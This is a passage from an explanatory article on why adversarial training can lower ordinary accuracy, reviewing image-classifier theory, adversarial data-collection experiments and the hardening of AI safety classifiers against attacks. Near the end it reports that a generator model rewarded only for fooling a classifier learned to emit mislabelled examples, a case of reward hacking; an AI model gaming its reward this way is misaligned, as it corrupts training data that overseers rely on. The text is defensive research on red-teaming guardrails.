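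How much ordinary accuracy fell depended heavily on the task. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 with smaller networks, ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% on photographs, but only from 99.4% to 99.2% on handwritten digits. The equation does not require natural error to rise when boundary error falls, and both could be zero on an easy enough problem.

### Real image classes are far apart

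Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images resemble the stripes. In four image datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes pixels by at most 0.031. After they removed three duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance in the dataset with the closest classes, photographs of house numbers, was three times the size of the attack.

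If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for attacks smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attack of this size leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label stays the same.

The example from Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because it uses normal distributions, which extend indefinitely, so the two classes overlap. The example also assumes an attack at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods, not the images, cause the trade-off seen on images.

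Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to find one from a limited number of examples. The networks they trained generalized poorly from their training examples. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap. On the house numbers, dropout raised one method's ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. Ordinary training with dropout still did better on unaltered images, at 96.7%.

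### Correct labels but too few examples

A person can label slightly altered photographs correctly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) therefore asked why training on correctly labelled attacks would reduce accuracy. They found that it can do so whenever there are too few training examples to determine the right answer.

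The smallest case has three features. The true score of an input is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Among the weights that fit its data, the learner picks those with the lowest sum of squares. Its first example contains only feature 3, so it learns w₃ exactly and sets the other two weights to zero. It then receives an extra, correctly labelled example containing features 1 and 2. This example determines only the sum w₁ + w₂, so the learner gives half of that sum to each feature.

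Suppose the true weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The learner now gives both features a weight of 0.5, which improves its estimate for feature 1 and spoils a perfect estimate for feature 2. The effect on ordinary error depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. Call these amounts v₁ and v₂. Before the extra example, the average squared error is v₁. Afterwards it is (v₁ + v₂)/4. If v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, although the new label was correct. For positive weights in general, the extra example does harm when

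v₂ (w₁ − 3w₂) > v₁ (3w₁ − w₂).

In a safety classifier, feature 1 might be an insulting comparison and feature 2 an everyday word that happened to appear in the same attack. The classifier gives weight to both, so the everyday word raises the score of many safe messages. Training on more examples that contain the word without the insult would correct the mistake.

Unlabelled data can correct it too. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label many unlabelled ordinary inputs, and then train a robust model on these together with the original data. In the three-feature case, this amounts to choosing the weights that fit both examples while keeping predictions on ordinary inputs as close as possible to the original model's. The learner then gives feature 1 a weight of 10/11 and feature 2 a weight of 1/11, and the error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues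 proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never raises ordinary error above the original model's.

With real images the method reduced the cost without removing it. Using 500,000 unlabelled images alongside CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues compared these results:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
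| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training recovered a little over half of the accuracy on ordinary images that was lost through adversarial training. When the attacker could only rotate and move the images, adversarial training did not lower this accuracy (95.0%, against 94.6% for ordinary training), and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

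Operators of safety classifiers have plenty of unlabelled ordinary messages, and they can label them with the classifier they had before adversarial training. An easy remedy to try is therefore to keep the hardened classifier's scores on these messages close to the old classifier's, although this would also preserve the old classifier's mistakes on them.

### When more data makes things worse

Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less as they added labelled examples. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that adding examples can also increase ordinary error. They studied two overlapping groups of points under attacks of different strengths. With weak attacks, each additional example lowered ordinary error. With medium attacks, ordinary error fell, then rose for a while, then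 fell again. When the attack was at least as large as the distance from the midpoint to each group's centre, there was a point after which each additional example raised ordinary error.

Their second model illustrates the reason. Harmful points lie just above a horizontal line and safe points just below it, in pairs at the same positions along the line. The classifier draws a boundary whose height can differ at each position, and where it has no data it uses the line itself, which is correct. Suppose an attacker can move a point further than the gap between the two classes. After seeing one harmful example, the classifier has to lower its boundary at that position far enough to catch every altered version, so it misclassifies the safe point there. A safe example has the opposite effect. Each new position in the training data adds one more misclassified point, until the classifier gets half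 of all ordinary points wrong.

Attacks this large move an input past ordinary examples of the other class, so its old label no longer makes sense. Min and colleagues say that attacks in practice rarely reach this strength. The equivalent for text would be a message rewritten so heavily that it is no longer harmful but is still labeled harmful. Checking the labels would remove such cases.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

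Recent proofs have made it clearer when robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if a classifier's boundary can take any shape, the best robust boundary lies close to the best ordinary one. The distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with an earlier result by Preetum Nakkiran, who found a problem on which every linear classifier has to give up accuracy or robustness.

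Morris and colleagues' finite-sample version of the guarantee may need as many as (1/ε)^(3d) examples for inputs with d dimensions, which is 10^30 when ε = 0.1 and d is only 10. Their proof therefore shows that flexible classifiers can avoid the trade-off with enough data, but a developer with a few thousand attacks can learn little from it about what to expect.

Adversarial training can still make restricted models less accurate, however much data they have. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in one family of problems it lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case where it doesn't lower it at all. The amount of accuracy lost also depends on which changes to the input the model must resist. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds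 that in linear regression, the accuracy lost by resisting most possible changes vanishes as the number of features grows, but the accuracy lost by resisting all of them does not. The second result is the relevant one for safety classifiers, because attackers search for the changes that work.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack makes hard training examples much harder but barely affects easy ones. In a simple classifier, an example's influence on training depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. For a hard example near the decision boundary, an attack might lower p from 0.62 to 0.38, which raises 1 − p by 0.24. The same attack might lower p from 0.993 to 0.982 for an easy example, which raises 1 − p by only about 0.01.

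Lee and colleagues found that networks under adversarial training learned the hardest images only by memorising their labels, and that leaving those images out improved accuracy on attacked test images. A training set built from a classifier's mistakes is almost certain to contain hard examples too. However, many of the hard images in the study were unrepresentative or wrongly labelled, whereas a well-checked attack on a safety classifier may be hard only because the classifier was not trained on anything like it. Removing such attacks would defeat the purpose of the training round.

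Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training still raised a network's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 20.9% to 32.2%. They then changed the training labels so that each altered image was also marked as altered. Ordinary error fell to 26.7%, and error under attack fell from 70.3% to 32.7%. Changing only the labels removed almost half of the added ordinary error, so at least some of it was avoidable.

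### What carries over to text

The mathematics above relies on a set of permitted changes, and text has no obvious equivalent. Adding "not" can reverse a message's meaning, and rewriting every word can leave it intact. Attackers who write messages from scratch, as in 2019, have no original to stay close to. Zhang and colleagues distinguish restricted from unrestricted attacks and deal mainly with restricted ones. Yang and colleagues warn that small pixel changes are only a small part of what attackers can do. The measured distances between image classes therefore don't show whether harmful and safe messages are far apart in any useful sense.

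The argument from human judgement carries over to safety classifiers. If people can agree on the labels of both the attacks and the ordinary messages, some classifier could label both correctly. The argument fails when the text doesn't show which label is right. A question about a dangerous chemical may come from a student or a poisoner, and a classifier can then rely only on cues that tend to accompany bad intent.

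Such cues resemble the weak features in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because an attacker can remove them. For example, the 2019 attackers mostly avoided profanity. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more generally that in-distribution accuracy often depends on shortcuts of this kind, so discouraging them often lowers it. But a classifier can keep flagging profanity while also learning to recognise veiled insults. In the Tsipras example this was impossible because the attack made harmful inputs look like safe ones on every weak feature at once. An attack that people can still recognise as harmful must differ from safe messages somehow, but the classifier may not be good enough to find the difference.

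Of these causes, the shortage of examples applies most directly to safety classifiers. Raghunathan and colleagues include replacing words with synonyms among the changes they consider, and a model can attribute an effect partly to each of two features even when the attack isn't small.

### One model for two kinds of data

Adding attacks to a training set means minimising a weighted average of two risks, one on ordinary data and one on attacks:

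(1 − α) × ordinary risk + α × attack risk,

where α is the weight on attacks. If one setting of the classifier minimises both risks, α makes no difference. If not, raising α can only lower attack risk and raise ordinary risk, or leave them unchanged. This holds for any model, provided that training finds the true minimum and there is enough data to measure both risks accurately.

As a simple case, suppose the classifier has a single adjustable number, both risks are parabolas of the same width, and their lowest points are a distance D apart. The minimum of the weighted average then lies a distance αD from the ordinary optimum, so the added ordinary risk is proportional to α²D². A small share of attacks therefore adds little ordinary risk, but the added risk rises faster as the share grows. With α = 10%, the added risk is 1% of what it would be if the classifier trained on attacks alone, and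 with α = 50%, it is 25%.

A more capable model can come closer to fitting both kinds of data, which makes D smaller. The 2020 classifiers trained on both kinds of message are consistent with this, since the larger one scored higher on both ordinary messages and attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the results on images, because large networks can fit even randomly labelled data. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for small classifiers, and for cases where developers keep a large model fixed and train only a few added parameters.

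### A changed share of harmful examples

Retraining on attacks often changes how common harmful examples are in the training data. The effect of this alone can be calculated exactly. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a message x is harmful are

log [P(harmful | x) / P(safe | x)] = log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | safe)] + log [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the share of harmful examples and p(x | harmful) is how often a message like x occurs among the harmful ones. If the share changes from π to π′ and nothing else does, the log-odds of every message move by

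log [π′ / (1 − π′)] − log [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 9,000 safe messages, and a developer adds 1,000 more harmful ones of the same kind. The odds of harm go from 1:9 to 2:9, so the log-odds of every message rise by log 2, or 0.69. A message that would have scored 0.33 now scores 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 flags everything that a threshold of 0.33 would have flagged before. Raising the threshold to 0.67 undoes the change. Because the log-odds of all messages rise by the same amount, the messages keep their order, and the classifier is no worse at telling harmful from safe. If the developer added enough harmful messages to match the number of safe ones, the shift would be log 9, or 2.20, and a message with a 10% chance of being harmful would score 0.5.

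This shift can't explain the false alarms in the 2019 experiment. Every source of training data had roughly nine safe messages for each offensive one, so π stayed near 10% no matter how the researchers mixed the sources, and the shift was close to zero.

### Collecting only the missed messages

The calculation assumed that the added harmful messages were like the old ones. But attackers contribute only harmful messages that the classifier missed, which changes p(x | harmful) even when π stays the same. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, sorted into three kinds that the classifier can distinguish. The second version replaces half of the harmful messages with ones that the classifier missed.

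| Kind of message | Safe | Harmful, before | Share harmful, before | Harmful, after | Share harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 10 | 80 | 89% | 40 | 80% |
| Borderline | 40 | 15 | 27% | 45 | 53% |
| Bland | 850 | 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 1.7% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier flags only blatant messages and misses 15 borderline and 5 bland harmful ones. Replacing 50 ordinary harmful messages in the training data with missed ones, in the same 3:1 ratio, raises the share of borderline messages that are harmful from 27% to 53%. This is above the threshold, so the retrained classifier flags every borderline message.

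On ordinary data, the classifier's recall rises from 80% to 95%, but it now flags 50 safe messages instead of 10, so its F1 falls from 84 to 78. Every label is correct, and exactly one message in ten is harmful throughout. The hardened classifier of 2019 differed from its control in the same way, with higher recall, more false alarms and a lower F1.

In general, let m be the share of ordinary harmful messages that the attacked classifier misses, and β the share of missed messages among the harmful training examples. If the missed messages are a fair sample of those that occur in ordinary data, the odds of harm for every kind of message the classifier used to let through are multiplied by

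1 − β + β/m.

In the table, m is 20% and β is 50%, so the odds triple. If the classifier had missed only 5% of harmful messages, the same β would multiply the odds by 10.5. The better the classifier is before a round, the more that round's missed messages distort its scores. Real attacks can distort the scores more or less than this, because people write attacks on purpose and may favour tricks that ordinary users never try.

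A higher threshold can reverse the loss of accuracy shown in the table, because blatant messages still score above borderline ones. This no longer works at β = 90%, because 44% of blatant messages in the training data would then be harmful, compared with 63% of borderline ones, and the classifier would rank the two in the wrong order for ordinary use.

Labeling a random sample of everything the classifier let through, including the safe messages, would prevent the shift because each kind of message would keep its true share of harm. The distortion arises only because attackers pick messages by their label as well as their wording. However, developers would have to label many safe messages to find a few harmful ones. In the invented data, only 20 of the 910 messages that the classifier let through are harmful. Adding safe messages that closely resemble the attacks, as Sangfor does for new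 categories of harm, approximates a random sample with less work, but the developer then chooses the ratio of harmful to safe messages and may include too many safe ones.

The table also assumes that the classifier can't distinguish harmful borderline messages from safe ones. If it could, the 45 harmful messages would raise the scores only of other messages like them, and the 40 safe ones would stay below the threshold. The loss of accuracy on ordinary data therefore depends on how many ordinary safe messages the classifier can't distinguish from attacks.

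## Controlled experiments on collecting data with and without a model to fool

If the calculation about missed messages is right, much of the harm from adversarial training comes from keeping only the attacks that succeed. Dinan and colleagues kept no failed attacks in their 2019 experiment, so it can't test this, but several larger experiments can. Most concern reading comprehension and natural language inference rather than harmful text, but they compare equal amounts of data and repeat the training runs, and in one the researchers chose at random who would attack a model.

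### Workers assigned at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid 741 crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlight each answer in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool the newer model ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, five for each of the same 10,000 passages. All workers earned a base pay of 75 cents per five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

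The researchers then built three equal training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For example, if three of a worker's five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the "fooling" set received those three. The "random draw" received three chosen at random from the same five, and the ordinary set received three chosen at random from the questions that the group without a model had written about that passage. The random draw still contains many questions that fooled BERT (probably half or more, judging by the numbers of questions and passages), but it also contains ones that BERT answered correctly.

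The table gives exact-match scores for RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, averaged over ten training runs. Exact match is the share of questions the model answers correctly word for word. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Trained on fooling questions | Trained on the random draw | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
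| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Three earlier sets of attacks | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| Twelve outside datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on fooling questions lowered scores on ordinary questions by 6.5 points. Only 1.9 of those points are due to workers trying to fool a model, since the random draw came from the same workers. The other 4.6 are due to dropping the attempts that failed. Dropping them added only about one point on fooling questions, because training on the random draw already gave 5.1 of the 6.3-point gain. On attacks that another team had collected earlier, the random draw did slightly better than the fooling set.

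The twelve outside datasets cover subjects such as biomedicine, news and film plots. RoBERTa scored higher on all twelve when trained on the random draw than when trained on the fooling set. Training on ordinary questions also beat training on the fooling set on every dataset except DROP, where the fooling set did better by almost 10 points. DROP's writers had also worked against a model, and their questions rely heavily on arithmetic. The people who wrote questions to fool BERT also seem to have discovered that it was weak at arithmetic.

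In practice, developers retrain the model that people attacked, and the results were worse in that case. BERT scored 68.6 on ordinary questions after training on ordinary data and 47.5 after training on the questions that had fooled it. It gained less than a point on fooling questions (34.4 against 33.6). Its scores also became erratic, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, so some runs probably failed outright. After training on the random draw, BERT scored 62.4 on ordinary questions and 37.7 on fooling ones, both higher than after training on the fooling set.

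The loss was much smaller with the questions written against ELECTRA. RoBERTa scored 75.8 on ordinary questions when trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA, 76.5 when trained on the random draw, and 77.3 when trained on ordinary data. The workers had the same instructions and bonus, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on which model they attack.

### The questions that attackers stop asking

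Kaushik and colleagues also counted the kinds of question in each set. Of 1,130 held-out ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". The random draw had 103 "when" questions and 182 "who" questions, and the fooling set had 50 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus switched to other questions, and the filter then removed most of the "when" questions they still wrote. A model trained on the fooling set was therefore given a third as many questions about dates as one trained on ordinary data.

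Profanity disappeared from the 2019 attack data in the same way. Attackers have no reason to write text that a classifier already handles well, but a retrained classifier still has to handle that text.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question and asking them to edit it until the model fails, which would keep the attacks closer to the ordinary mix of questions. They did not test this.

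### Attacks on stronger models

The earlier attacks in the table come from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which asked crowdworkers to fool one of three question-answering models and kept only the questions that succeeded. The models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The control was 10,000 questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard dataset whose writers had no model to fool. The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on 10,000 questions of each kind, again in exact match and averaged over ten runs.

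| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6 | 11.0 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 64.8 | 29.0 |
| Fooled BERT | 59.5 | 28.2 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 56.2 | 30.2 |

Training on attacks against the weakest model lowered scores on ordinary questions by 3.8 points and raised scores on attacks against the strongest model by 18 points. Training on attacks against the strongest model lowered the first by 12.4 points and raised the second by 19.2. The harder attacks therefore tripled the loss on ordinary questions and added only about one point of robustness. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which a better classifier's missed messages distort its scores more, and the last round of a hardening programme always uses attacks on the best classifier so far.

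Doubtful labels may account for some of the loss. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each test question. At least one of them matched the writer's answer on 88% of the questions that fooled BiDAF and 83% of those that fooled RoBERTa. They removed the other questions from the test sets but not from the training sets, so perhaps one in six of the training questions written against RoBERTa had an answer that others couldn't reproduce.

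Some attacks also succeed only because of chance differences between training runs. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random start, it correctly answered 19% of the test questions that had fooled the original. For RoBERTa, the figure was 16%. A gain of that size on attacks may therefore come from retraining alone, so a fair measure of robustness needs a comparison with a model retrained without adversarial data.

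### Adding older ordinary data

Few developers would train on attacks alone. When Bartolo and colleagues combined each set of attacks with all 87,600 SQuAD training questions, the loss on SQuAD disappeared. RoBERTa scored 73.2 with SQuAD alone and between 73.5 and 73.9 with any attack set added. Its score on the hardest attacks still more than doubled, from 16.1 to 34.7. The attacks on the strongest model were now the most useful.

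*Adversarial NLI* reports the same for natural language inference. RoBERTa trained only on its 163,000 adversarially collected examples scored 83.5% on the standard SNLI test, compared with 92.6% after ordinary training. But when the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced about a sixth of the ordinary data with those examples, accuracy on SNLI stayed level (93.3% against 93.2%) and accuracy on the first round of attacks rose from 48% to 73%. The accuracy of BERT, an older model, fell by about a point on MNLI, the other standard test set, once all three rounds were in its training data.

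All of these tests came from the same source as the ordinary data in the mixture. Kaushik and colleagues also tested on other sources and found a different result. They added the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, on which they had originally trained BERT. The table shows RoBERTa's scores with those questions alone and with each new set added. The outside averages are again calculated from the published scores.

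| Test | Original data only | + fooling | + random draw | + ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 73.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| New ordinary questions | 32.7 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 75.0 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 7.3 | 49.5 | 47.6 | 41.5 |
| Twelve outside datasets | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |

The fooling questions made almost no difference on the original source. On the twelve outside datasets, they lowered the average score by 4.4 points from the earlier version's, with drops on ten of the twelve, although the earlier version's score comes from a single model. The random draw and the ordinary questions each raised the average slightly.

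A team that watched only its original test set would have seen a change of less than one point and released the model. Old ordinary data protects a classifier's performance on similar text, but it doesn't replace new ordinary examples. On Kaushik and colleagues' new ordinary questions, the model trained on the fooling set scored lower with the old data added (58.3) than without it (67.9). This may be because the old questions outnumbered the new ones two to one and were poor preparation for that test on their own.

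### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when collection continues for much longer. To make that affordable, they limited the natural language inference task to ten paragraphs from old books, chosen to include science, biography, history and fiction. Crowdworkers wrote statements that a paragraph either did or did not support, and a model had to tell which.

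Three groups of just over 100 workers each wrote 550 statements per group per round for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model. The static group tried to fool one fixed version of RoBERTa, and the dynamic group tried to fool a version that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. They kept about 7,000 statements per group.

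For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 on which crowdworkers mostly disagreed with the intended label. People reached 93.2% accuracy on the rest.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data, collected without a model, gave the highest accuracy. Then its benefit levelled off while the adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which therefore scored about 79%. The model trained on static data scored between the two. All three differences were larger than the choice of test statements would explain. However, each method had only one group of workers, and another hundred people might have written better or worse statements.

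Dynamic data also gave the best results for ALBERT, a different language model that nobody had attacked. ALBERT reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data. This was a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's, so some of the benefit from the attacks was specific to RoBERTa.

Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a dataset for detecting models that rely on words shared between sentences. All three scored about the same as each other and as the model they started from, so the extra rounds neither harmed nor improved accuracy on these outside tests.

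Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider dynamic examples the better buy in the long run, since ordinary examples had largely stopped helping. Ordinary data is the better buy for a small budget because it gave better results in the early rounds and cost about half as much.

### How the adversarial examples differed

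Wallace and colleagues compared the three datasets after cutting them to the same size.

| Measure | No model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
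| Accuracy when guessing without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share supported when nearly all words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The first three rows measure diversity. To measure similarity, the researchers scored each statement against the most similar other example and averaged the scores, so a lower number means less repetition. Dynamic examples were the least repetitive. Static examples were slightly more repetitive than ordinary ones, probably because a trick that fools a fixed model keeps working, so a worker paid per success has no reason to look for another.

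Length and reading level measure complexity. The grammar of the dynamic examples also grew more complex from round to round, while the grammar of the other two datasets stayed about the same. As the model learned, workers had to write more elaborate statements to fool it, and they still succeeded less often.

The last two rows measure surface cues, which researchers in this field call artefacts. A model that sees only the statement, and not the paragraph, should do little better than guess. If it reaches 75%, the wording of the statements must reveal the label. Attackers reduced this cue because they could easily fool a model that relied on it by writing a true statement that sounded false. They also made statements that copy the paragraph's words less likely to be true. Static attackers reduced these cues about as much as dynamic ones did, so retraining the model each round seems to have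 done more to improve variety than to remove known cues.

These differences are all modest, and the experiment doesn't show which of them raised accuracy. But they are evidence against the worry that attackers would fill the data with a narrow set of odd examples.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies differ in whether they trained on failed attempts to fool the model. This difference gets little attention but probably matters most. Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their dynamic data therefore corresponds to Kaushik and colleagues' random draw, which lowered performance on ordinary questions by 1.9 points, and not to the fooling set, which lowered it by 6.5. *Adversarial NLI* also kept failed attempts for training, and the model had labelled more than four fifths of its examples as the writer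 intended. The studies that found large losses on ordinary data, including the 2019 study, kept only the examples that fooled the model.

The amount of data per passage also differed greatly. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 150 statements per paragraph after four rounds, when ordinary data still gave better results, and around 700 by the end. People writing without a model keep finding new material when they have thousands of passages, but they run out of new things to say about a single paragraph. After that, examples written to fool a model are more useful. Kaushik and colleagues' single round may have stopped well before that point.

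Updating the model can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Like Kaushik and colleagues' workers, the static group faced an unchanging model, yet after 20 rounds its data still trained better models than ordinary data did. Updating the model added a further gain.

The tests in the two studies favoured different sides. Kaushik and colleagues took their ordinary test questions from the group that wrote the ordinary training set, which gave that set an advantage. Wallace and colleagues used a test written by specialists in language inference, three of whom co-wrote the study. The specialists had no model to fool, but they set out to write challenging examples covering many kinds of reasoning, so their examples may resemble attacks more than a hurried crowdworker's writing. A second test, which pooled held-out statements from all three groups, gave the same ranking, but two thirds of those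 statements came from people trying to fool a model.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Both studies are consistent with attacks being a poor use of effort early on and a good use of it once ordinary data has become repetitive, provided that developers keep the failed attempts. Ordinary data takes longer to become repetitive when the task is more varied, and messages to a chatbot are far more varied than statements about ten paragraphs.

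### How many rounds help

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that repeated rounds of data collection can stop helping after the third. In each round of their mathematical model, annotators find a fair sample of the current classifier's errors, which is added to the training mixture for the next classifier. Training is imperfect, so each classifier may still get a share ε of its training mixture wrong. A majority vote of three classifiers trained this way reduces the error from about ε to about ε², because the vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%, though the true error could be some multiple of that under the proof.

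Further rounds have no such guarantee, because the classifier can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Each new batch of errors shrinks every older batch's share of the training data. With 20 equal batches, a classifier allowed 5% error can get one whole batch wrong and still meet its target. Shirali and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no choice of weights for the batches prevents this. They also simulated the process on two popular datasets and found that progress could stall there too.

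Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and a classifier makes real mistakes on 5% of inputs. If we collect the cases where the classifier and the label disagree, about 2 in 7 will be labelling errors. Once real mistakes fall to 1%, labelling errors make up two thirds of the collection. Unless someone checks the labels, each round trains the classifier on a larger share of labelling errors as it improves. Wallace and colleagues checked every label, and their model kept improving well past round three.

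Most measurements with fewer rounds show early gains and then a plateau. In *FORK* (2026), an attacker and a guardrail take turns learning from each other, with four updates each. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time before any update to the guardrail, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. Against later versions of the guardrail, the success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The guardrail completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of harmless tasks throughout, so here the extra rounds neither improved nor worsened its performance in ordinary use. These figures come from the 65 pairs of tasks used in training, so they show how training went more than how the guardrail would do on new tasks.

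In *Adversarial NLI*, by contrast, examples from later rounds were more useful for training than the same number from earlier rounds. On each turn, workers faced a model picked at random from several trained with different random seeds, so they couldn't fill a whole round with examples that exploited the quirks of one training run.

### Safety classifiers and attacks written by models

Language models have since come to do much of the attackers' work, and two recent studies used them to harden safety classifiers. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, compared static and dynamic collection with the same budget and number of examples. A classifier trained on a fixed set of attacks written in advance caught 89.6% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks. Recall rose to 92.5% when the same attack methods were rerun against the current classifier during training, and to 95.0%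 when the attacker also adjusted its methods to what that classifier missed.

This supports Wallace and colleagues' finding that updating helps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that trained a filter for descriptions of injury, also regretted updating its own model so rarely. But Qi and colleagues made this comparison on recall, the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches. A classifier that had simply become more likely to flag any prompt would also catch more harmful ones, so we can't tell from the three figures whether updating makes it worse on safe prompts.

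In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) report measures that do help to separate the two. They trained a language model to write examples that would be hard for a small safety classifier, then trained the classifier further on 10,000 of them. The table shows F1 before and after, along with average precision, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

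| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.6 | 57.2 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.5 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| WildGuard | 81.8 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| HarmBench | 83.9 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 |

On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, F1 fell by more than 11 points even though the classifier had become better at ranking harmful messages above safe ones, because its threshold was now in the wrong place. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100% and recall can be calculated directly from F1. Recall there rose from 72% to 78%, which suggests that the retrained classifier was flagging more messages overall. Most ToxicChat messages are harmless, so flagging more of them probably meant many more false alarms. A higher threshold should recover the lost F1.

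Ilin and colleagues had no control group of new examples written without a classifier in mind, so the shift may have come from adding any new data rather than from the difficulty of the examples. They also ran into the labelling problem that Shirali and colleagues describe. When they rewarded the writing model only for causing errors, it soon started producing harmful text labelled safe and safe text labelled harmful, because a wrong label is the easiest way to make a classifier look mistaken. This version of the method brought little improvement.

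### Limits of evidence from balanced tasks

Reading comprehension has no harmful class, and in Wallace and colleagues' data the two labels were nearly balanced, with 55% to 59% of statements unsupported by the paragraph. Both studies therefore measure how often a model is right and weight every error equally. As in the earlier worked example, a balanced test can hide a large rise in false alarms. Neither study had a threshold to adjust, so their losses and gains can't be converted into changes in recall at a fixed false positive rate.

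The weakening of surface cues may not carry over to safety classifiers either. Wallace and colleagues' attackers wrote true statements that looked false and false statements that looked true, which weakened cues in both directions. The 2019 attackers wrote only offensive messages, so their style could become a new cue that more rounds would strengthen. A team hoping for Wallace and colleagues' result would also have to pay people to write harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags.

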